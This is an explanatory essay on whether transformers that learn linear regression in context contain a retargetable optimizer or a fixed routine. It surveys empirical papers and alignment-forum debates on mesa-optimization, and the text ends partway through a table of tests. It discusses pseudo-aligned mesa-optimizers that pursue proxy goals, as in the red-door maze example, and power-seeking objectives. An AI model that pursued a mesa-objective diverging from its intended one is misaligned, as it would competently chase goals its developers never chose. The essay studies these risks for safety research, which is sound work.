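# Are the optimizers that transformers learn in context general-purpose or task-specific?

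## Background: regression in the prompt and the claim that a transformer optimizes

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. A transformer's weights are fixed after training, but the network can often adapt to an unfamiliar task if the prompt contains a few examples of it, an ability called in-context learning. From 2022 on, several groups studied this ability by training small transformers on regression, the statistical problem of fitting a function to data points. Some concluded that the trained network runs its own optimization algorithm while it processes the prompt. AI safety researchers took notice because an older line of theory treats optimizers that arise inside trained networks as a possible source of danger. How much the regression results matter for that theory depends on whether the networks contain a general search process that could serve another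 goal or a routine for one kind of problem.

### Learning a function from the prompt

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates in-context learning with a translation prompt. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a large language model continues with "dog". It is hard to tell from this example how much the model learns from the prompt, because its training data included both French and English, and the examples may only indicate which familiar task to carry out. So Garg and colleagues replaced language with a setting in which they controlled every function the network could have seen.

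Their protocol, which much of the later work took over with small changes, runs as follows. Draw a weight vector w, a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution (d was 20 in the main experiments). Draw inputs x₁, x₂ and so on in the same way. For each input compute the output y = w·x, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Then write the pairs out as a prompt,

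(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x),

and train the network to output w·x for the final input x. The vector w never appears in the prompt, and every prompt in the basic protocol gets a fresh one, so the network has to extract what it needs about w from the pairs. Training scores the network at each position along the way and minimizes the average, over random prompts, of

(1/(k+1)) · Σᵢ (M(Pᵢ) − yᵢ₊₁)², with i running from 0 to k,

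where Pᵢ is the prompt cut off after i pairs and one further input, and M(Pᵢ) is the network's prediction for that input. The class of functions behind the prompts, here linear functions of 20 variables, is the task family.

The network was a scaled-down relative of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. It started from random weights and received no text. It trained for 500,000 steps on 64 prompts each, which covered 32 million weight vectors. Garg and colleagues then tested it on new vectors, scaling the error so that a network that always answers zero scores 1. The trained transformer reached 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Twenty noiseless examples are enough to determine twenty unknown weights, so the best possible method has zero error from that point on, and the transformer came close.

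Garg and colleagues showed that the network could not have performed this well by storing the weight vectors from training and looking up the nearest one. The best match among all 32 million would still leave an error of about 0.2. They also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, and it did about as well as the original, even though the best stored match would leave an error of about 0.5. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, describes a mathematical counterpart for a much simpler network with a single attention layer. With long prompts and plenty of training data, that network handles new functions exactly as well as those it was trained on once the number of distinct training functions exceeds the number of input dimensions.

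The network has evidently picked up some procedure for linear regression, then. Low error does not reveal which.

### The candidate algorithms

All the candidates start from squared error. For a trial weight vector w and N examples, it is

L(w) = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual outputs. Ordinary least squares picks the w that makes this sum as small as possible. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs in a column y, and the answer has a closed form:

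ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The inverse exists only if there are at least d linearly independent examples. With fewer than d examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the convention is to take the shortest.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights and minimizes L(w) + λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared entries of w. Its solution differs from the previous formula by one term:

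ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

with I the identity matrix. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares back. A positive λ pulls the estimate toward zero, which helps when the outputs are noisy. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, note that if the noise has variance σ² and the true weights have variance τ², then λ = σ²/τ² gives the lowest average error.

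Gradient descent gets to an answer by small corrections and never inverts a matrix. It starts from some guess, often w = 0, computes the direction in which the error rises fastest (the gradient) and moves the other way. If one divides the squared error by 2N, which tidies the formula and leaves the minimum where it was, a single step is

w′ = w − (η/N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Each example moves w along its own input vector, and moves it further when the current prediction for that example is worse. If η is small enough, w approaches the least-squares solution as the step is repeated.

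The methods give different answers even with one weight and two examples, such as x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4. Least squares returns w = 2, and ridge regression with λ = 5 returns w = 1. Gradient descent from zero with η = 0.1 reaches 0.5 after one step and 0.875 after two. Because the answers differ, a researcher can give a network many prompts and check which method's answers it reproduces. A match is evidence only about the network's outputs, and different computations can produce the same outputs.

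One special case will matter later. After a single step from w = 0, the prediction for a new input x is

w′·x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x),

a sum of the known outputs, each weighted by how well its input lines up with the new one.

### What the layers of a transformer do

A transformer turns its prompt into a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. In Garg and colleagues' set-up, each x is one token and each y is another, padded with zeros to the length of x. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the network as a series of additions to these vectors. Each token has a residual stream, a running total that starts as the token's initial vector. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back to it. The stream itself does no processing and only carries results from earlier layers to later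 ones.

Attention layers move information between tokens. For a given token, the layer computes a vector called a query and takes its dot product with a vector called a key from each token it can draw on. It then sums a third set of vectors, the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. In a standard transformer, a function called softmax first converts the dot products into positive weights that sum to one. Linear self-attention omits the softmax, so its output is a sum of values times dot products. The one-step prediction above has the same form, and several papers used this resemblance to construct explicit sets of transformer weights.

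A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each token separately. It applies a nonlinear function to the token's vector and adds the result to the residual stream, so it can transform information that attention has already moved to that token but cannot bring in more from elsewhere in the prompt.

The weights are the same for every prompt, so anything the network infers about a particular w must be stored in its activations, the temporary vectors in the residual streams, which are discarded when the prompt ends. The number of layers is also fixed, which limits how many steps of any iterative method the network can run in one prediction.

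### When a trained network counts as an optimizer

The vocabulary for the safety question comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Ordinary training qualifies, since it searches through possible network weights for ones with a low loss. The paper calls this training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. Training sometimes produces a network that is itself an optimizer. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and the criterion by which it selects outputs the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but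 not the mesa-objective, which is whatever training found that did well on the training data, so the two can differ. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network and does not imply a separate agent inside it.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not by its behavior. A bottle cap, in their example, reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm, and the person who designed it did the searching. In their view, most image classifiers are similar, because training has optimized them for low error but they do not in general optimize anything themselves.

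Under this definition, a network might return the least-squares answer to every prompt and still not be an optimizer, because it can compute that answer from the closed-form formula without comparing any candidates. Gradient descent fits the definition more naturally, since it moves step by step through possible weight vectors toward lower error. It is also the procedure Hubinger and colleagues have in mind when they describe the base optimizer. So it mattered to safety researchers when papers began to report gradient descent in particular.

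### How the regression results became a claim about mesa-optimizers

Garg and colleagues had concluded only that their network encodes some learning algorithm. Later in 2022, Akyürek and colleagues proved that transformer layers can carry out a gradient step or a step toward the ridge solution, and then compared trained networks with textbook methods. A 16-layer network closely matched ordinary least squares. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and a single layer was closest to one step of gradient descent, though not very close. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) built by hand a linear self-attention layer that performs one gradient step on squared error. They then trained another such layer from scratch on regression and found that its weights agreed with the handmade ones after correcting for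 scale. They wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", citing the 2019 paper for the idea, but said that their findings covered only small transformers and simple regression problems. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) reported a similar mechanism in transformers trained only to predict the next element of a synthetic sequence. They said they used "mesa-optimizer" to stress that the mechanism is acquired through training, whereas the 2019 definition also requires an objective represented inside the system.

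Some readers accepted the claim in full. In the discussion of *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a summary on an AI alignment forum, the commenter davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that the networks have squared error hard-coded into them and cannot be given another objective. In a separate forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, an engineer posting as Blaine recalls the excitement ("Finally, an accidental mesa-optimizer in the wild") and then a closer reading that dampened it. The clean match held for one layer of linear attention on toy problems and became less exact as the networks became more like those used in practice. The result was also hardly accidental, since the researchers had trained these networks specifically to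 fit functions from a prompt. The sequence-prediction experiments partly answer this last objection, though their data also came from simple artificial systems.

The claim persists in the technical literature. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained single layers of ordinary softmax attention and found that a layer with two or more attention heads approximates a corrected form of one gradient step. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) summarizes earlier work on regression by describing the transformer's internal solver as "basically the gradient descent algorithm".

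That phrase can be read in two ways. It could mean that training has produced a search process for which squared error is merely the current target. Such an optimizer is retargetable, meaning that it would minimize something else if the prompt, an internal state or some small part of the network were changed and the rest were left alone. The phrase could also mean that training has produced a fixed routine, whose arithmetic matches gradient steps on squared error for one family of problems, with no place to substitute another objective. The two could give exactly the same predictions on prompts from the family used in training.

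## Why dangerous learned optimizers are pictured as retargetable search

The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires a search and an objective represented inside the network, but it does not require that the objective be replaceable. Yet safety researchers who warn about learned optimizers usually describe general problem-solvers that would work just as well with a different goal. This picture comes from an argument about what training tends to produce and how efficient search works, and several researchers who take AI risk seriously dispute some of its steps.

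### One skill, many possible goals

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent trained to navigate mazes, where it earns reward for reaching a door and every door happens to be red. In those mazes, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent that seeks red things will still navigate skillfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned, because its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data and departs from it elsewhere. They also allow that an agent might simply fail in the new mazes, in which case it would be malfunctioning without pursuing any objective.

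Retargetability affects which of these outcomes to expect. If the agent's route-finding works for any destination, training only had to supply one that coincided with doors in the training mazes, and the agent will be as good at reaching it as it would have been at reaching doors. If the agent instead consists of many small reactions tuned to corridors with red doors at the end, its skill and its apparent goal come from the same tuning, and new surroundings will probably damage both. A general search would stay competent under whatever objective it ended up with, including in situations that never came up in training. Danger does not strictly require retargetability, though, because a narrow optimizer with a bad objective can still do harm within its domain.

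### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues use compression to explain why training might produce a search. Some tasks require a complicated policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), while training methods tend to favor simple networks. A simple network can implement a complicated policy by storing a procedure for working out the right responses instead of the responses themselves.

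Their example is a single long maze. A list of the correct turns needs an entry for every junction, whereas a program that finds a path through any maze is fairly short. If the base optimizer selects strongly enough for short descriptions, it might produce a general maze solver even though the training data contained only one maze. A search can also identify the important features of its surroundings while it runs, so training does not have to build them in.

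The saving from search depends on the task. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but a single tree search guided by rules of thumb plays well in all of them. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few simple rules, so a search would save nothing. A classifier trained on random noise has no structure to exploit, so no procedure would be shorter than the list of answers.

Hubinger and colleagues add a small model of how variety in the environment pushes in the same direction. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit cuts the set of remaining options in half. The base optimizer has P bits to spend, and the environment contains N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of optimization for itself costs f(x) bits. The base optimizer has to spread the remainder over all N instances, while the network can direct its own x bits at whichever instance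 it meets. The total for each instance is then

(P − f(x))/N + x,

and the model assumes that the base optimizer picks the x that makes this largest.

As an invented example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 instances, the best choice is x = 5, and advance tuning supplies 997.5 of the 1,002.5 bits each instance receives. With 100 instances, the best choice is x = 50, and tuning supplies 75 of the 125 bits. With 1,000 instances, the base optimizer should put its whole budget into the internal optimizer, which gives each instance 100 bits, compared with 10 from tuning alone.

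This is presented as a toy model, and its result relies heavily on the assumption that the cost f(x) does not depend on N. The stated reason is that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in every environment. Part of the generality in the model's result is therefore assumed from the start.

Both arguments also apply to variation in the problems, not in the goal. A maze solver that training has selected for brevity must handle new walls, but it never has to find the longest route or the one with the fewest left turns. Similarly, a regression transformer is trained on millions of different weight vectors but only one loss. Compression is a good reason to expect the transformer to compute its answers rather than look them up, as Garg and colleagues found it does. But compression is not yet a reason to expect the transformer to have a component that would let another loss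 be swapped in.

### General-purpose search

In August 2022, John Wentworth tried to supply that reason in *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022). The post opens with Benito, whose job had included building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and resolving neighbors' complaints about a party. People can take on nearly arbitrary goals like these and work out what to do. Wentworth calls the planning part of this ability general-purpose search: a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it. Such a process is retargetable by definition, because it accepts other goals from the class.

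The definition leaves open how the process works. Wentworth points out that people rarely plan by generating complete candidate plans and throwing out the bad ones, a method the forum calls "babble and prune" and the one many readers had pictured. For example, someone who needs groceries and has a full calendar looks for a free hour first, because time is scarce and stores are plentiful. Then they choose a store near wherever they will be, and perhaps move the trip to the end of the day so that the frozen food does not melt. They work through constraints and fill in details later, without comparing whole plans.

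Large problems also break down into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a path-finding program looks for routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco or Sacramento and continues from there. A program that takes endpoints as inputs can call itself on each leg, while one with Seattle built in needs separate machinery for each. So a search that accepts goals is useful even to a system with a single final goal. Wentworth expects a retargetable process mainly because of this recursion, since the compression argument alone would allow a hard-wired one.

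Efficient search also needs heuristics, rules of thumb that direct it to promising options, and heuristics tend to be specialized. Wentworth describes two ways around this. The first is relaxation: ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide to the full one. If one ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, can use the length of that line. For each place n that it has reached, it computes

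g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the distance traveled so far and h(n) is the estimated distance still to go, and it explores the place with the smallest sum next. If the exit moves, the same recipe produces a new h.

Second, many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a busy person planning a meeting or a trip to the movies does well to settle the time first. Wentworth explains this by saying that the goals people pursue in one environment run into the same few constraints, such as time, money and the laws of physics. Distant parts of the world also tend to affect each other only through a small number of summary variables, so influence over those variables helps with many different goals.

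Wentworth then argues that if training favors compact networks and the problems are varied, it should favor a few general components over many specialized ones, provided the architecture can express them. Thane Ruthenis commented that there is also a more direct pressure toward generality, because agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they could not have memorized a response, and failure there can be fatal. Wentworth agreed that the post had missed this point.

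The argument assumes that gradient descent favors networks with short descriptions and can find a search that fits within a network's limited computation. Its other premises are about search itself: a search is shorter to describe than the behavior it produces, efficient search passes goals to itself, and good heuristics either carry over between goals or come from a general method. These premises about search would be equally true or false of a program that a person wrote, so one can examine them without training a network.

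### The proposal to redirect the search

If a network does contain a retargetable search, the retargetability that makes it dangerous also suggests a remedy, which Wentworth (2022) calls "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The remedy assumes that the AI has developed such a search and has formed an internal concept that matches something its developers want, such as the user's intention. The developers would use interpretability tools, methods for reading a network's internal computation, to locate the concept and the search. They would then rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at the concept.

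Retargeting the search would remove the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, because the developers would set the mesa-objective directly. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, for which a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic. They might also have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, before a half-formed optimizer with the wrong goal could cause trouble. If networks have no retargetable search, the plan fails, but Wentworth suggests that such networks might also be less dangerous, if dangerous intelligence requires that kind of search.

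### Heuristics that serve only one goal

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that the systems people worry about will contain a retargetable search. He considers this a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by fairly weak arguments. Computation also limits search. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is generating plans worth comparing. If the criterion for comparing them were replaced, the network would still be selecting among plans it had generated for the old purpose.

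Wentworth replied that this treats all search as brute force and overlooks algorithms such as A*. Shah answered that redirecting A* requires changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and that heuristics are very specific to both the goal and the setting. More powerful systems would presumably need even more specialized heuristics. Wentworth responded that relaxation generates a heuristic for each new goal, and that many heuristics don't depend on the goal anyway.

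Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole network is a search with a single goal stored in its weights. Gradient descent would likely fill such a network with shortcuts for that goal, since the network never pursues any other. In the other design, search is a subroutine, and the rest of the network formulates subgoals and passes them to it. Wentworth had roughly this second design in mind. But Shah could not see what the mesa-objective of that system would be, because the part that formulates the subgoals does much to determine the system's behavior. Shah also asked why gradient descent had not already hard-wired a concept of reward, if developers could replace that part with a hard-wired concept of human values without crippling the system.

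Wentworth answered that the search could be recursive, so that developers would redirect only the outermost call and the search could still set its own subgoals underneath. Shah agreed that this design was plausible and that the objection about efficiency does not clearly apply to it. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role. They had a similar disagreement about people. Shah did not expect that someone with full access to edit an adult's brain could easily redirect its search. Wentworth thought they could, but that the result would be quite unlike a normal human, because most people act on stored habits most of the time.

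In a comment collected in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, Mark Xu argues that the best optimizers for a given computing budget can hardly be retargetable in general. His example is Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its search through possible moves would serve any goal, but its speed comes from specialized heuristics that work only for winning. Xu imagines redirecting Stockfish to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, that goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. The example still works if the goal is instead to have as many pawns as possible after move 60.

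Stockfish usually cannot follow a line of play to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the position there. A page from the University of Vermont reproduces part of the hand-written scoring function that older versions used. For the middle game, the function compares the two sides' pieces, the squares they occupy, their mobility, their threats, the state of their kings and their passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). These features matter because they help predict who will win.

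For the pawn collector, the scores are badly wrong. The function rewards a passed pawn because it may soon become a queen, but a pawn that becomes a queen no longer counts as a pawn. A queen, normally worth about nine pawns, is now useful only for protection. Stockfish can also consult endgame tables, which store the result of best play for every position with only a few pieces left. Those results are for players trying to win or draw, so Xu notes that someone would probably have to recompute the tables from scratch. The program can keep the rules of chess and its procedure for exploring moves, but it loses most of what makes it strong. Xu expects that finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would take a separate learning process.

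The goal changes more in Xu's examples than in Wentworth's. Straight-line distance works for every exit of a maze because every exit is a place. Collecting pawns is a different kind of goal from winning, although the board and the rules are the same. Another commenter, Leon Lang, summarized Wentworth's claim as saying that heuristics are independent of the goal, at least among goals of a similar type. Relaxation could still supply a heuristic for collecting pawns, but it would probably be crude compared with the scoring function that Stockfish's developers had refined for winning. A system can therefore be retargetable within a narrow class of goals and useless outside it.

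Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that large networks with varied training data find general techniques, and that the systems people worry about are the ones that generalize well. Xu replied that even general systems are much better at some things than at others, just as people are better at climbing mountains than at playing Go. Xu also expects heuristics to multiply a system's speed, so a specialized optimizer would outperform a redirected one by about as much as one generation of machine learning methods outperforms the last. Kokotajlo thought an inefficient redirected system could still be good enough, as long as developers redirected its competitors too. Evan Murphy pointed out that, even if Xu's objection holds, developers who can read a search's target but cannot change it could start training again and steer the training toward a better target.

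### Whether training selects for search

Hubinger and colleagues had already raised other objections, based on training pressures that work against search. Developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it once, so it is often more efficient to do the optimization during training and leave the network with well-tuned heuristics. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and a partly built search algorithm may not improve performance. They also expected a penalty on running time to disfavor mesa-optimizers, though they expected a penalty on description length to favor them.

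Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, builds on that last contrast. The compression argument is strongest when only a program's length matters. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order, is probably among the shortest sorting programs but is useless in practice. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, perhaps 50 steps deep with a set amount of memory, to get the best approximate answer. Comparing candidates uses computation that could have gone toward a better direct policy. Vendrov allows an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where search may need little extra computation.

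Wentworth's account of general-purpose search partly changed Vendrov's mind. In the comments, Vendrov called general methods for producing heuristics a strong argument for expecting inner optimizers that resemble A*. Vendrov found the argument from recursion even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which can apply the same weights repeatedly. Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness. Wentworth had argued that a solution that needs fewer parameters leaves the others free to vary, so it fills more of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov replied that developers should then be able to shrink a large language model to a tenth of its size or less, but in practice performance dropped sharply after a reduction of about half. Vendrov thinks gradient descent favors small weights, which is not the same as favoring short descriptions. Lucius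 Bushnaq, another commenter, had preliminary mathematics suggesting that the two may be nearly equivalent.

The transformer architecture also affects how much training favors search. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, notes that each layer of a transformer has its own weights and passes information only to later layers. If a search needs to evaluate options at five points in the computation, the network has to learn the evaluation five times. This cancels much of the saving in description length and makes recursion inefficient. The post still agrees with Wentworth that training gives some advantage to retargetable search in a network that has a single final target and solves problems in parts. These limits apply to one pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning can repeat a step many times because it reads its own text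 back in, but the regression transformers give each answer in a single pass.

Vendrov and Wentworth also disagreed about the word "search", a disagreement that is hard to avoid when discussing regression. Vendrov calls a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. By that standard, ordinary gradient descent is a central example, but a network that runs about five gradient steps over a huge space and then acts is not very search-like, because most of the optimization lies in whatever set up the starting point and the error signal. Wentworth counts gradient descent as search because it accepts a very broad class of objectives. Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition seems to admit even the matrix inversion that solves least squares, unless the requirement of a broad range of goals rules it out. Read strictly, that requirement should rule it out, because the formula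 works for any data set but only one loss.

Beren Millidge, in *Orthogonality is expensive*, treats the question as a trade-off between generality and efficiency. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could in principle have almost any goal. Several commenters objected that the thesis is about which systems are possible, whereas Millidge was writing about whether one system can switch goals while it runs. Millidge agreed and suggested "well factoredness" as a better name.

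A fully factored agent has a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks them and a planner that uses both. A programmer can replace the reward function without changing the other parts. But planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation, so developers often train a policy that maps situations directly to actions. Training then does the computation for planning in advance, which Millidge calls amortized optimization in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Such a policy takes little computation to run, but it may perform very poorly under any reward function other than the one it was trained on. Training end to end on one reward can narrow the agent further, since it need not learn facts about the world that are irrelevant to that reward.

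Millidge therefore expects real systems to fall at different points between full flexibility and full specialization, depending on which constraints are tightest. Designers sometimes choose flexibility despite its drawbacks. Velez-Garcia (2025) found that learning to evaluate and refine whole trajectories was a robust alternative to learning a policy directly when an agent had to reach different goals using only recorded data. The designers built in the evaluation step, so the result doesn't show whether gradient descent would produce one by itself. One commenter on Millidge's post cautioned that dangerous misalignment needs only a very weak form of orthogonality, since even a specialized agent can pursue the wrong goal.

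Both accounts give reason to expect that regression transformers learn a fixed routine. The weight vector changes from prompt to prompt, but the loss is always squared error, so Wentworth's reasons for making the goal an input are mostly absent. The network answers in one pass of limited depth, and a gradient step on squared error does not require minimizing some other loss along the way. Millidge's trade-off therefore favors specialization. If these networks do contain a fixed routine, as nostalgebraist's objection holds, that is weak evidence about systems trained on many goals. A retargetable optimizer would be far more informative, because it would mean that gradient descent had produced generality that the task never rewarded.

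## What would distinguish a retargetable optimizer from a fixed routine

nostalgebraist's objection, made in the comments under the forum summary *Paper*, rests on a difference between two sorts of program. A general differentiator accepts any function f and returns its derivative f′, the rate at which f changes. A fixed derivative computes one particular function g, which happens to be the derivative of something.

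A general differentiator can evaluate (f(w + h) − f(w − h))/2h for a very small h, which gives about 2w when f(w) = w² and about 3w² when f(w) = w³. A fixed derivative might just return 2w, which is right for w², but it can't differentiate w³ because it doesn't take f as an input. In nostalgebraist's view, the transformers of von Oswald and colleagues are fixed derivatives because they contain no logic for taking the gradient of an arbitrary function, so one could not redirect them to absolute error. Someone could probably build similar layers for absolute error, nostalgebraist adds, but those layers would just have a different gradient fixed in their weights.

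The gradient step shows what such a change involves. Suppose a loss adds up a penalty ℓ(r) for each example's error r = w·x − y. Then one step on the average penalty is

w′ = w − (η/N) Σᵢ ℓ′(w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

For ℓ(r) = r²/2, the derivative ℓ′(r) is r, and the formula becomes the earlier squared-error step. For absolute error, ℓ(r) = |r|, and ℓ′(r) is +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the error. Suppose three examples all have x = 1, their outputs are 0, 0 and 9, and the current guess is w = 1. The errors are then 1, 1 and −8. A small step on squared error raises w toward the mean of 3, while a small step on absolute error lowers it toward the median of 0. If a network's arithmetic uses r directly wherever ℓ′(r) would go, the network has no separate ℓ that could be replaced.

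nostalgebraist finds it "vacuous" to call such a program an optimizer. If an optimizer need not adapt when the objective changes, every program is one: just pick a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does. A program that prints the date maximizes a score of 1 for printing the date and 0 for anything else. Derivatives are no harder to find, at least in one dimension, where every continuous function is the derivative of its own integral.

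This argument refutes any definition based only on outputs, but it is less decisive against the 2019 definition, which also requires an internal search. Unlike printing the date, gradient descent is a search even if its loss can never change. nostalgebraist partly agrees, granting that it is informative to say the transformers implement gradient descent on squared error, provided that the whole phrase names one computation and not a general method with squared error plugged in.

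The distinction also limits what the result can explain about language models. Nostalgebraist argues that a routine with a built-in loss cannot account for their in-context learning if that learning includes working out the objective from the prompt. Blaine raises the same difficulty in *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, asking how GPT would determine the loss from a prompt in ordinary language.

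### Chan's borderline cases

Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC), who wrote the summary, thought it made sense to define an optimizer as a retargetable search process, and linked to nostalgebraist's clarification. But Chan was unsure how to apply the definition. Suppose a circuit (a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation) could do gradient descent on absolute error, squared error or the largest single error. Chan didn't know whether it would be enough for the prompt to determine which error the circuit used, or whether the circuit would still count if no prompt could switch it but changing one parameter inside the network could. It was also unclear how much of the circuit someone could change before it became a new circuit rather than the old one with a new target. Chan suspected that there might be no clear cutoff, as with the word "agent", and left the rest to future work.

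Of Chan's three losses, absolute and squared error differ only in ℓ′, a function that applies to each error separately. Minimizing the largest error, which gives w = 4.5 for the outputs 0, 0 and 9, requires comparing the errors of all the examples and acting on the biggest. A circuit with a replaceable ℓ′ could therefore switch between the first two losses and still be unable to handle the third. A circuit that handles all three might consist of three complete routines and a switch, and would then fail on a fourth loss. Passing Chan's prompt test would therefore show that the network can select an objective, but not that it can accept a new one.

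Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, make a similar distinction in mathematical terms. In their "task-specific mode", each algorithm gets its own attention layer. In their "prompt-programmable mode", the weights stay frozen and the prompt supplies the algorithm. They prove that both modes are possible, but not that ordinary training produces either. The prompts in an earlier version of the paper are also unlike ordinary instructions. To make the frozen network imitate a particular attention head, Hu and colleagues write that head's weight matrices into the prompt as a long list of numbers. Whoever redirects the network has to supply the new routine, and the network only executes it. Chan's question about how much one may edit therefore applies to prompts too, since a prompt can contain the whole procedure instead of stating a goal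 and leaving the network to find a way of reaching it.

Attempts to define agents face the same difficulty about where a system ends. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes, roughly, that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In regression, one might double every answer before scoring it and see whether the network halves its answers. The formal definition uses "mechanism" variables to represent the changes to which an agent adapts. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that this definition doesn't settle what makes a variable a mechanism, so two descriptions of essentially the same system can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it is an agent. It also calls the resulting algorithm theoretical rather than practical.

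Another commenter in the thread had a different reservation, that "most functions are perfectly safe to optimize." The commenter's example was a program that minimizes (x² − 2)², which will find the square root of 2 and do no harm. Tendencies such as seeking power depend on an objective that scores outputs by their real-world consequences. Chan had replied to an earlier version of this point that it would be odd to reserve the word "optimizer" for power-seeking systems, since gradient descent on a network's weights would then not count. The commenter did not dispute that such processes are optimizers, only that they are the ones people worry about. On this view, a transformer that could switch among a thousand regression losses would still not be dangerous, but it would be evidence that training can produce replaceable objectives, which is a narrower and more testable claim.

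### Generality over data, task families and objectives

Success on new inputs and new weight vectors shows that a network generalizes over data, but it does not show that its optimizer is retargetable, since a fixed routine can also work on new data. Training does not guarantee even this generalization. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) drew training weight vectors from part of a sphere and found that networks handled the whole sphere only once that part was large enough. A network that fails such a test may have learned something narrower than a regression algorithm, and even a network that passes may only be able to minimize squared error.

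Generality over task families is harder to interpret, because each family favors a different method. Lasso suits outputs generated by a weight vector that is mostly zeros, since it penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero. Huber regression suits data with outliers, since it penalizes large errors less steeply than squared error does. A nearest-neighbor method, which copies the outputs of similar inputs, suits data that follow a different rule in each region of the input space. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, trained transformers on a mixture of such families and asked whether the networks switch methods to match.

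Zhang and Ma trained their networks only on next-token prediction, so a switch from ridge to Huber regression can serve the same objective even though the two methods minimize different functions. When a prompt contains outliers, a Huber fit predicts the true value better. To make the switch, the network has to infer which family the data come from, but it does not need a replaceable goal.

To test generality over objectives, a researcher has to keep the examples the same and change the loss, which defines the best answer. For the outputs 0, 0 and 9, the best single prediction is 3 under squared error, 0 under absolute error and 4.5 if the goal is to minimize the largest error. The test also needs data for which different losses have different best answers. The basic prompts of Garg and colleagues don't meet this requirement, because with 20 noiseless examples the true weight vector minimizes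 all three losses. Tests on such prompts therefore can't show which loss a network minimizes or whether it could minimize another.

### Redirecting by prompt, internal state or weights

A researcher can try to change the objective through the prompt, the network's activations while it runs, or its weights. The table lists the expected result in each case and also covers tests that change only the data or the task family.

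| Test | Retargetable optimizer | Fixed routine | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs and weight vectors | Accurate answers | Accurate answers | A learned prior or an unsuitable step size can cause failure |
| New task family, same loss | A good fit if the search covers the new family | The old kind of fit, even where it suits the data badly | Training may have included the family |
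| Prompt specifies another loss, same examples | The answer that minimizes the new loss | The old answer, or a meaningless one | The prompt may not reach the objective, or training may have included the loss |
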